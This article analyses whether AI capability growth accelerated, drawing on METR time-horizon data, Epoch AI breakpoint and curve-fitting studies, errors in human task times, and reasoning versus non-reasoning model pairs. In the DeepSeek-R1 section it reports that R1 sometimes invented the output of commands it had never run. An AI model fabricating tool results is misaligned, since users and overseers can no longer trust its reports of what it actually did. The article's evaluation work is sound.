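The last two rows end at the same model, but the doubling time falls from 151 days to 93 when the window starts with GPT-4o, at the end of the plateau. Steady growth at 151 days per doubling would have given GPT-4o a horizon of about 25 minutes. Its actual horizon was 5 minutes, which put the frontier 2.3 doublings behind that trend. The horizon then doubled six times in 560 days. Steady growth accounts for 3.7 of those doublings, and the other 2.3 make up for the stall before GPT-4o.

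This is a bias only if horizons tend to return to a steady trend. If 2023 was simply a slow year, there was no catching up to do, and a doubling time of 93 days fairly describes the growth that followed. The 830-day estimate is also very rough. METR's interval for GPT-4o alone runs from 3 to 10 minutes, and a horizon of 6 minutes instead of 5 would reduce the doubling time for the slow period to about 550 days.

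GPT-4 was a large jump over GPT-3.5, which had a horizon of 0.6 minutes on TH1. METR has few tasks that short, so its estimate for GPT-3.5 is rough, but it implies that the frontier doubled 3.2 times in the year before GPT-4, or once every 115 days, about as fast as in 2025. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, a period that includes both the jump and the plateau after it, the horizon doubled every 201 days, close to the long-run figure of 196. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 on the same suite, it doubled every 113 days. Starting the comparison just after the jump therefore exaggerates the speed-up, but growth since mid-2024 is still much faster than before when the jump is included.

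### Breakpoint analyses

A breakpoint analysis joins two straight lines at the date that minimizes the total squared error. Epoch AI ran one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had the highest score when released. Of the 5,000 candidate dates tried, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The highest score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards.

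Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both add a penalty for each extra parameter to a measure of error, and a lower total is better. The BIC for a least-squares fit is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. Two segments scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for one line. Epoch AI converted the AIC gap into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, both in favour of a break. When it resampled the frontier points 2,000 times, two segments won about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. That is decent evidence of a break, but it doesn't say much about its size or date. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date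 from March 2023 to August 2024.

That entire date interval falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Reasoning models could still have caused the change, because Epoch AI's method can produce a date that is too early. It required the two lines to meet, so if the frontier jumped in September 2024, the lines could reach the higher level only by bending before the jump.

Epoch AI dated the break in METR's horizons to October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. Another analyst fitted the same kind of joined lines to METR's frontier models and also found that they had a better BIC than a single line. The analyst then refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break date was April 2024. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and one in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023. Epoch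 AI's date and this median are six months apart, and o1-preview was released between them.

Searching over thousands of dates also makes a break easier to find. Even if the true trend is straight, a break at some date will happen to fit the noise well, and the search will pick that date. BIC's penalty treats the date as one ordinary parameter, which is probably too lenient. Neither analysis compared the joined lines with a curve that steepens gradually, so they show at most that the trend bent, not that it bent at a particular time.

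### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI made that comparison in April 2026. It judged each curve by how well it predicted models that it had not yet seen, which is a harder test than fitting the past. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index built from several sets of competition and research-level problems
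- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI calculated the mathematics and WeirdML indexes with item response theory.

It also prepared each dataset in four ways, in case the choice of models drove the result. One version kept only models that beat every earlier release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two were daily series: one carried the best score forward until the next record, and the other drew straight lines between records. If developers release models more often, a frontier made of flat steps can seem to rise faster than it does, and the straight lines guard against this.

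Epoch AI then fitted eight curves. In the table, y is the score (for METR, the log horizon) and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Form | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump, change slope or do both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint, as BIC prefers | Changes at most once |
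| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's data, where y is a logarithm, the curve labelled exponential means that the doubling time itself shrinks exponentially.

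Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff (January 2024 for METR's horizons) and predicted what came later. Then it added one observation, refitted and predicted again, until it ran out of data. The main score was the typical size of the error for releases within six months of the cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with the short history available. It also calculated errors for the next release alone and for windows of 3, 9 and 12 months.

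In the study's last step, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations. It dropped each model in turn, or each successive tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials was counted among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate way to see which curves come close, not a formal test.

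The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. All three measures gave strong evidence against a single linear trend since 2023, and the main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. On any single measure, however, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate, and its results don't rule out that growth is still speeding up.

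WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single trend line predicted its data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on work under such tight limits, which would fit a speed-up that comes from particular kinds of training. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

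Cross-validation makes it harder for a flexible curve to win by fitting noise, but it can't correct for choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had done well when it included a separate line for them. That line also needs at least two reasoning models before it can predict anything, so the split's advantage can only come from forecasts from late 2024 onwards. Splitting by model type is also nearly the same as splitting by date. Epoch AI points out that developers increased RL, inference compute and written-out reasoning over the same few months, and a better fit for two lines can't separate their effects.

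### How much depends on GPT-4

Epoch AI repeated the split with ECI data from 1 September 2026. The frontier of reasoning models had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the frontier of non-reasoning models by 6. On the date of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line is about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two years of roughly straight growth after the break are also weak evidence against the curves that keep accelerating.

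The older rate depends heavily on one model. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line is fitted to ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 126.5. The other nine models all came out within a year of each other. Without GPT-4, the slope of the non-reasoning line rises from 6.4 points a year to 10.8, while the jump between the non-reasoning and reasoning lines hardly changes, at 4.9 points. On the ECI, the jump is therefore more robust than the change in slope. Reasoning models started well above the others, but they may have improved only about 1.3 times as fast as the non-reasoning models of 2024.

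Results from METR's TH1 horizons, as Epoch AI lists them, depend on GPT-4 in a similar way. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, 14 models had the longest horizon when they were released. A single trend line through them gives a doubling time of 166 days, while separate lines give 258 days for the five non-reasoning models and 138 days for the nine reasoning models. The jump between the lines almost disappears this time, as the reasoning line is only about 20% higher when o1-preview was released. BIC is 5.3 points better for two lines than for one, which is fairly good support for two.

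| Frontier models on TH1 | One line (days) | Non-reasoning line (days) | Reasoning line (days) | BIC prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 166 | 258 | 138 | Two lines, by 5.3 |
| Without GPT-4 | 145 | 195 | 138 | One line, by 2.5 |

Removing GPT-4 reverses the result. A single line with a doubling time of 145 days then fits the models from November 2023 to November 2025 well enough that a second line doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. This is partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, already had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, double GPT-4o's and three months before o1-preview came out. Its October version had a horizon of 30 minutes.

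There is no good reason to discard GPT-4, but a conclusion that reverses when one model is removed is weak. Even without GPT-4, the TH1 data show that growth since late 2023 has been faster than one doubling every seven months. They do not clearly show that it sped up again when reasoning models arrived. The case for that second speedup is probably stronger on TH1.1, the version Epoch AI tested in April, because METR's new measurements lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 models and raised those of most later ones.

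### Curves that steepen or level off

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used the results on individual tasks to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the trend all at once, rather than in two steps as METR does. On TH1.1, a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points. The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

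The shapes are similar over the past data but give quite different forecasts. The average date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic, while the S-curve almost never reaches that length. Adding METR's older models revealed a kink that one smooth trend could not easily fit, with a flatter trend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is consistent with the breakpoint dates in spring 2024. The analysis did not fit a line with a break to the full data, so it does not show how much better a break would fit. Using every task result also did not help to choose between the shapes, because the evidence about the trend's shape depends on the number of models and their release dates.

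Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that growth had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. After that point, an S-curve gains fewer minutes each month than the month before. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

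Their method gives recent models nearly all the weight because it minimises squared errors in minutes, while METR works with logarithms. It counts a 5-minute error the same for GPT-4, whose horizon it would double, as for a model with a horizon of over two hours, where it is trivial. All the models up to GPT-4o, with horizons under 10 minutes, therefore hardly affect the curve. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues note that the two fits are not directly comparable because they minimise different things.

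Later models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the frontier was roughly 100 minutes, puts the ceiling near 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the paper's data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

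Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that bears more directly on reasoning. It multiplies a base capability by a reasoning term, which counts only for models with reasoning training:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve. The base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models, and the reasoning component was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, the apparent exponential is two S-curves, with reasoning driving growth as gains from base models slowed, and growth will slow unless a new source of improvement appears. The average squared error was 204 with S-curves for both components, against 2,875 with exponentials. But these errors were measured on the same 15 models used for fitting, and the two-component S-curve version did worse than the plain S-curve.

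An S-curve's growth rate on a logarithmic scale has already halved by the inflection point, so a slowdown should have been visible before June 2026. METR's estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, published in November 2026, shows no sign of one. A longer-lasting reasoning component could still fit, because the data can't show when a curve will level off until it starts to.

### Few models, from few companies

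The TH1.1 trend since 2023 is fitted to 11 frontier models. Fitting two separate lines with a free break date takes five parameters (two starting levels, two slopes and the date), which leaves six degrees of freedom for estimating how much the models scatter around the lines. If developers had made a few different release decisions in 2024, the test result could have changed.

Even 11 overstates the amount of independent evidence. Of the 14 record-setters on TH1, OpenAI made eight and Anthropic five. Successive models from one company share staff, training data, methods and sometimes most of the underlying model. If OpenAI finds a better way to train, several points on the chart rise together, and a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. The ECI data are even more concentrated in one company, since OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on Epoch AI's reasoning frontier.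 Two of those 10, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computation per answer.

Resampling the models, as Epoch AI did for the ECI, does not remove this problem, because it treats each model as independent of the others. Resampling whole companies would account for the dependence between models from the same company, but with only two or three companies the intervals would be too wide to be useful. New releases can improve the estimate of the growth rate for reasoning models, but not the trend line for 2023 and early 2024. METR could improve that line only by testing more models from that period, some of which developers have already withdrawn.

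## Whether the measurement itself could produce the change

A bend in METR's trend could come from the tasks instead of the models if measurement errors inflated later horizons more than earlier ones. The table shows how large such an error would have to be on TH1.1 if the true doubling time had stayed at the long-run 196 days.

| Period | Opus 4.5's measured horizon (minutes) | Its horizon at the long-run rate (minutes) | Error that would explain the gap |
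|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 | 320 | 114 | 2.8 times |
| From GPT-4o | 320 | 36 | 8.8 times |
| From Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 320 | 158 | 2.0 times |

On TH1, a 1.6-fold error would explain the growth since GPT-4. A twofold error is quite possible in this kind of measurement, but a ninefold error is hard to believe. The growth in 2025 is therefore easier to attribute to measurement error than the jump in late 2024, unless something about the tasks made that jump unusually easy.

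### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same step up in difficulty for an AI. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They wrote the logarithm of the odds of success as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time for the task, α is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is METR's curve with one steepness for all AIs, which Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline. They let f be a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, which could bend anywhere as long as it never fell.

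A fuller version used item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, with tasks in the same family sharing part of that scatter. It also allowed for repeated runs being far from independent. When an AI attempted a task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3, and moving from a 3-minute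 horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Most of the rapid rise in late 2024 took place inside this range, which makes the timing suspicious. GPT-4 entered the range in March 2023, GPT-4o was still near the bottom in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 left it that December, 21 months after GPT-4 entered. A modest improvement in the models could have carried them across quickly.

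The flat stretch also makes the horizons of the GPT-4 models hard to estimate. If tasks of 3 and 25 minutes are about equally difficult, an AI that solves half of them could have almost any horizon in between. GPT-4o's horizon matters most because the fits for the period since 2024 start with it. If its horizon were 10 minutes instead of 5, the doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 would rise from 93 days to 112.

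But the flat stretch probably explains less of METR's trend than this suggests. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results across the whole suite, and that curve passes through the flat stretch without following its shape. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores (α) directly and rescaled them to METR's axis, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. Over the roughly 14 doublings between GPT-2 and the models of early 2026, that R² implies a typical gap of only about a quarter of a doubling. METR's horizons are in effect a measure of ability on the suite, expressed in minutes, and equal steps on its chart represent roughly equal gains in ability. The 3.6 doublings between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore reflect a large improvement in the models' results.

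Correcting the horizons should make the crossing look more abrupt, because a small gain in ability becomes a large gain in minutes wherever f is flat. Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimated horizons differ from METR's mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. They plotted the new horizons against release dates but did not calculate a new doubling time. Their model does not use release dates, and they do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

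The flat stretch has little effect above 30 minutes, where the spline is close to straight again, and for the strongest AIs the new curves nearly coincide with the old one. The flat stretch therefore cannot explain why the frontier time horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also saw little curvature in the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, though tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. Neither analysis covers tasks much longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could also flatten or steepen at those lengths, which would affect the doubling time estimated from the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

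### Errors in the human times

If METR misjudges how long its tasks take people, the horizons are wrong even when the curve is right. ErnestScribbler's recalculation suggests that the trend would largely hold. It allowed for tasks with few timed attempts, for failed attempts, and for times that were guessed because nobody succeeded. The confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% increase would only lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 144, still far below 196.

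In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original paper, explained why the growth rate is so stable. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR's times were accurate for the shortest tasks but gradually became too long, reaching twice the correct length for the longest tasks, the error would be one doubling out of 13. That would change the growth rate over the full range by less than 8%.

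Kwa also passed on an objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The wide range of task lengths does much less to limit the effect of such an error over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled only 2.4 times. If one of those doublings came from exaggerated task lengths, the true doubling time would be 193 days, and the whole speed-up in that period would disappear.

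Cunningham's worry applies more to TH1.1 than to TH1. In January, METR reported that 6 of the 14 tasks of at least eight hours in TH1 had human times, compared with 5 of 31 in TH1.1, so the number of these tasks with estimated lengths rose from 8 to 26. Human times for such long tasks are expensive to collect. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculated that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubted that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

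In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, for tasks where METR had both an estimate and a measured time. A single person's time was within a factor of three 80% of the time. Even errors that are equally likely in either direction can bias the horizons of the strongest models, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest in the suite. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter on average than METR's figures for them.

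Barry estimated the effect by adding more random noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no noise. For models before Opus 4.5, the 50% horizons hardly changed. This is good evidence that random errors did not produce the growth of early and mid-2025, when the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 was 89 days on TH1.1 and 126 days on TH1. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the horizon by 36%, but the uncertainty ranged from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

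He also tried a cruder check, counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, well short of a factor of two, although the check would miss a two-hour task that METR had estimated at six. Neither check fully resolves Cunningham's concern, because the errors he has in mind would all go in the same direction.

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the opposite bias, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

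### Running out of difficult tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. Scores on an ordinary benchmark then cluster near the maximum, and progress seems to stop. Lee's example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, partly because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum, so when a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon becomes long and very uncertain.

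TH1.1 approached this point with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours, but the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR added its 16-hour warning to its results page three months later.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same results give Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon. Most of the figures below come from Barry's note. The first is Becker's, presumably from before METR corrected its fitting error in March, and the third is calculated from a percentage Barry gives.

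| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's fit before the correction | about 14.5 hours |
| METR's corrected fit | 12 hours |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected fit, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Corrected fit, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The third row deserves extra weight because using the same steepness for all models gave the best predictions on held-out tasks. By these figures, the apparent jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was at least partly an artefact. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the previous few months' acceleration was real.

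The measurement is much less likely to have produced the faster trend since 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out about 1,060 days later. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time is 138 days. If it is 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest figure in the table, the doubling time is 163 days. Both calculations use GPT-4's unadjusted horizon, but these adjustments change the horizons of older models very little. METR had also found the faster growth before Opus 4.6, in fits that ended with Opus 4.5.

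The horizon of Opus 4.5 was uncertain, though adding more long tasks had reduced the uncertainty. The upper end of its interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. In January, when the published figure was still 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, those two values give doubling times of 151 and 101 days. The March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, matters less than this uncertainty.

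The 80% horizon is a partial check because it falls at much shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks. For Opus 4.6 it was about 70 minutes. A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noticed that the 80% horizon stalled after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then returned to roughly its earlier slope at a higher level. Another reader found that Opus 4.6 lay close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. If that pattern is real, the horizon jumped once and its growth rate did not change permanently.

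This evidence is limited, because the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon and so is not independent of it. Noise in the human times also biases the 80% horizon downwards. Still, the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the original paper, so their separation in 2026 is another reason to distrust the longest 50% horizons.

### Training on tasks like METR's

Even perfectly measured horizons could overstate how quickly AI is improving in general. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that frontier models' horizons were between one and four hours during 2025, a range in which TH1 had only 14 tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks private, but the paper on HCAST, the largest source of tasks in the suite, describes each one. Most of the tasks in that range are machine learning engineering or cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into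 a system to find hidden text. A developer could write or buy similar tasks and train its models on them.

This could happen without anyone cheating, because developers want models that are good at these things anyway. shash42 notes that OpenAI openly aimed for them with its Codex coding models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may show the same effect in reverse. It solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly security contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on such material because it could help attackers. That is a guess, but it illustrates how a decision about one subject could shift a model's overall horizon.

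RL makes the argument more serious because a program can score the tasks in METR's suite. Kwa conceded in his note for METR that anything a program can grade can also become an RL environment, a practice task with automatic rewards. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones developers train models on, and Kwa said this would be hard. METR also tends to write tasks that it expects models to manage within a year or two, so its choice of tasks may favour the skills that developers are about to improve.

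If this argument is right, RL did cause the faster growth in horizons, because the models' improvement on METR's tasks was real. But their ability on other kinds of work would have grown by less. The trend would then be a poor basis for predicting when AI could do a month of ordinary office work, even though it measured progress on well-defined programming problems well. Targeting would also need to have increased around 2024 to produce a bend, since developers had already been training models on code for years. The arrival of large-scale RL on checkable tasks makes such an increase plausible.

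A small number of tasks would be enough to produce the change. A commenter on shash42's post gave average success rates of 66% for o3 and 75% for Opus 4.5. If the 170 tasks in the suite count equally, that difference is about 15 tasks. The horizon rose by 1.6 doublings between the two models, so one doubling corresponds to nine or ten additional tasks. On TH1, growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 exceeded the long-run trend by 0.7 doublings, or about seven tasks at that rate. The conversion is rough because METR weights tasks by family and some tasks affect the fitted curve more than others.

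shash42 had also suspected that METR's logistic curve produces a steady exponential trend almost automatically. The replies answered this well. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth, and another reader got a similar trend from a method that assumes no particular curve, though with wider intervals. The employee's explanation was that the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. shash42 largely accepted this, but still thought that the overlap between METR's topics and the developers' priorities was the greater risk.

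METR has checked for direct training on its tasks. About 15% of TH1.1 is public: 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, one of the 66 very short SWAA tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. When Barry left these out, the 50% horizons of most models rose or fell by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the RE-Bench problems were removed. On four of those problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%.

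Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation problems, so Barry thought the results were legitimate and showed how much a few tasks can matter. This is evidence against leaked tasks, but it can't rule out the targeting shash42 describes. A model trained on hundreds of security contests would do better on METR's private ones even if it had never seen them.

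Other benchmarks should help show whether METR's tasks are unusual. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the faster trend might be an artefact of METR's focus on coding, but reports a similar speed-up in Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, so a quirk of METR's own suite is an unlikely explanation. This is a weaker reply to shash42, because developers train for the other benchmarks too. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's graph, argued in a 2026 exchange at Transformer, a publication about AI, that benchmarks with the same faults cannot confirm one another. He was discussing METR's own comparison of horizons across domains, where many of the task lengths are again estimates.

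Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration it found may be smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

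## Models compared by reinforcement learning and by pretraining scale

The cleanest way to measure what RL adds to a time horizon would be to train a copy of a pretrained model with RL, then run both the original and the copy on METR's tasks in the same scaffold. No frontier developer seems to have published that experiment. But some have released pairs of models that share a base model (the network produced by pretraining), or that outsiders believe share one. OpenAI also released a model that was pretrained at a much larger scale and had no reasoning training.

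The table gives METR's horizons for these models. Most come from data METR published in June 2025 with its tests of Chinese models. A few differ by a minute or two from METR's January 2026 figures. "Early 2025" means the set of about 80 tasks METR used just before TH1.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Release | Suite | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | December 2024 | TH1 | 18 | 9 to 35 |
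| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | January 2025 | TH1 | 27 | 14 to 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | December 2024 | Early 2025 | 33 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | January 2025 | Early 2025 | 35 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | No | March 2025 | TH1 | 23 | 11 to 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | Yes | May 2025 | TH1 | 31 | 13 to 64 |
| GPT-4o | No | May 2024 | TH1 | 9 | 4 to 18 |
| o1-preview | Yes | September 2024 | TH1 | 22 | 11 to 40 |
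| o1 | Yes | December 2024 | TH1 | 39 | 18 to 82 |
| o3 | Yes | April 2025 | TH1 | 92 | 46 to 169 |
| GPT-4o | No | May 2024 | TH1.1 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| o3 | Yes | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-4.5, early version | No | February 2025 | Probably early 2025 | about 30 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | March 2024 | TH1 | 6 | 3 to 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | June 2024 | TH1 | 18 | 9 to 35 |
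| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | No | October 2024 | TH1 | 29 | 13 to 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | February 2025 | TH1 | 54 | 28 to 89 |

Many of the intervals overlap, but much of the error is common to the models, so the differences between the models are more certain than the intervals suggest.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented pair comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reports in its R1 paper that it started from V3's base model and applied RL mainly to maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. METR ran both models in the same scaffold, with small adjustments for each.

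R1's horizon was only slightly longer than V3's. The difference was 0.5 doublings on TH1, or about three and a half months of growth at the long-run trend, and 0.1 doublings on the early 2025 tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) called the small difference surprising, because the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview was much larger. After DeepSeek updated both models in the spring, the gap on TH1 was 0.4 doublings. The updated R1 had a shorter 80% horizon than the updated V3 (3.8 minutes against 5.3), so the reasoning training did not clearly make it more reliable.

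R1 had improved far more on some other tests. METR noted that it beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, which both consist of programming contest problems. It gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software, and 3 on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. RL had made R1 much better at solving self-contained problems, but this hardly carried over to METR's tasks, where an agent has to run commands and respond to the results.

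METR's staff saw why when they read the transcripts. R1 sometimes made up the output of a command it had not run. It sometimes issued no command, or several at once, when told to issue exactly one. It was also bad at recovering from its mistakes, and METR thought it might have done better to start over than to debug its own code. METR speculated that basic training as an agent could improve it significantly.

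V3 is an imperfect control because it also had some RL. DeepSeek also trained it on reasoning examples generated by an R1-series model, according to the company's report on V3. V3 may therefore already have had part of the benefit of R1's training, which would shrink the gap between the two models. METR also gave R1 a budget of 8 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per run, compared with 2 million for V3, though it did not expect a larger budget to help V3 much.

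The pair is good evidence that reasoning RL of the kind DeepSeek used did not by itself multiply time horizons. It provides little evidence about agentic RL, since R1 seems to have had very little of it.

### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

OpenAI's models show a much larger gain, but it is less certain how they are related. OpenAI has said that it trained o1 and o3 with large-scale RL and used more of it for o3. It has not said which base model either one started from. The comparison depends on outsiders' common assumption that both started from GPT-4o or a close relative.

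| From | To | Days | Doublings on TH1 | Doublings expected at the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 206 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| o1 | o3 | 132 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 338 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the base model did stay the same, post-training and the extra computation that reasoning models use when they run raised the horizon tenfold in 11 months, to about three times what the long-run trend would have given. On TH1.1 the rise was 24-fold, or 4.6 doublings, so its size depends a lot on the task suite. If OpenAI also improved the base model, some of the rise came from pretraining.

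Part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 may also come from the scaffolds. METR ran GPT-4o in its basic scaffold, Modular, and o1 in the more elaborate Triframe. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) suggests that this matters. It found Modular inadequate for V3, another non-reasoning model, which performed significantly better in Triframe. Kwa and colleagues also spent two to three engineer-weeks improving o1's performance, more than they spent on almost any other model. But even if better software had doubled GPT-4o's horizon to 18 minutes, o1's would still have been more than twice as long.

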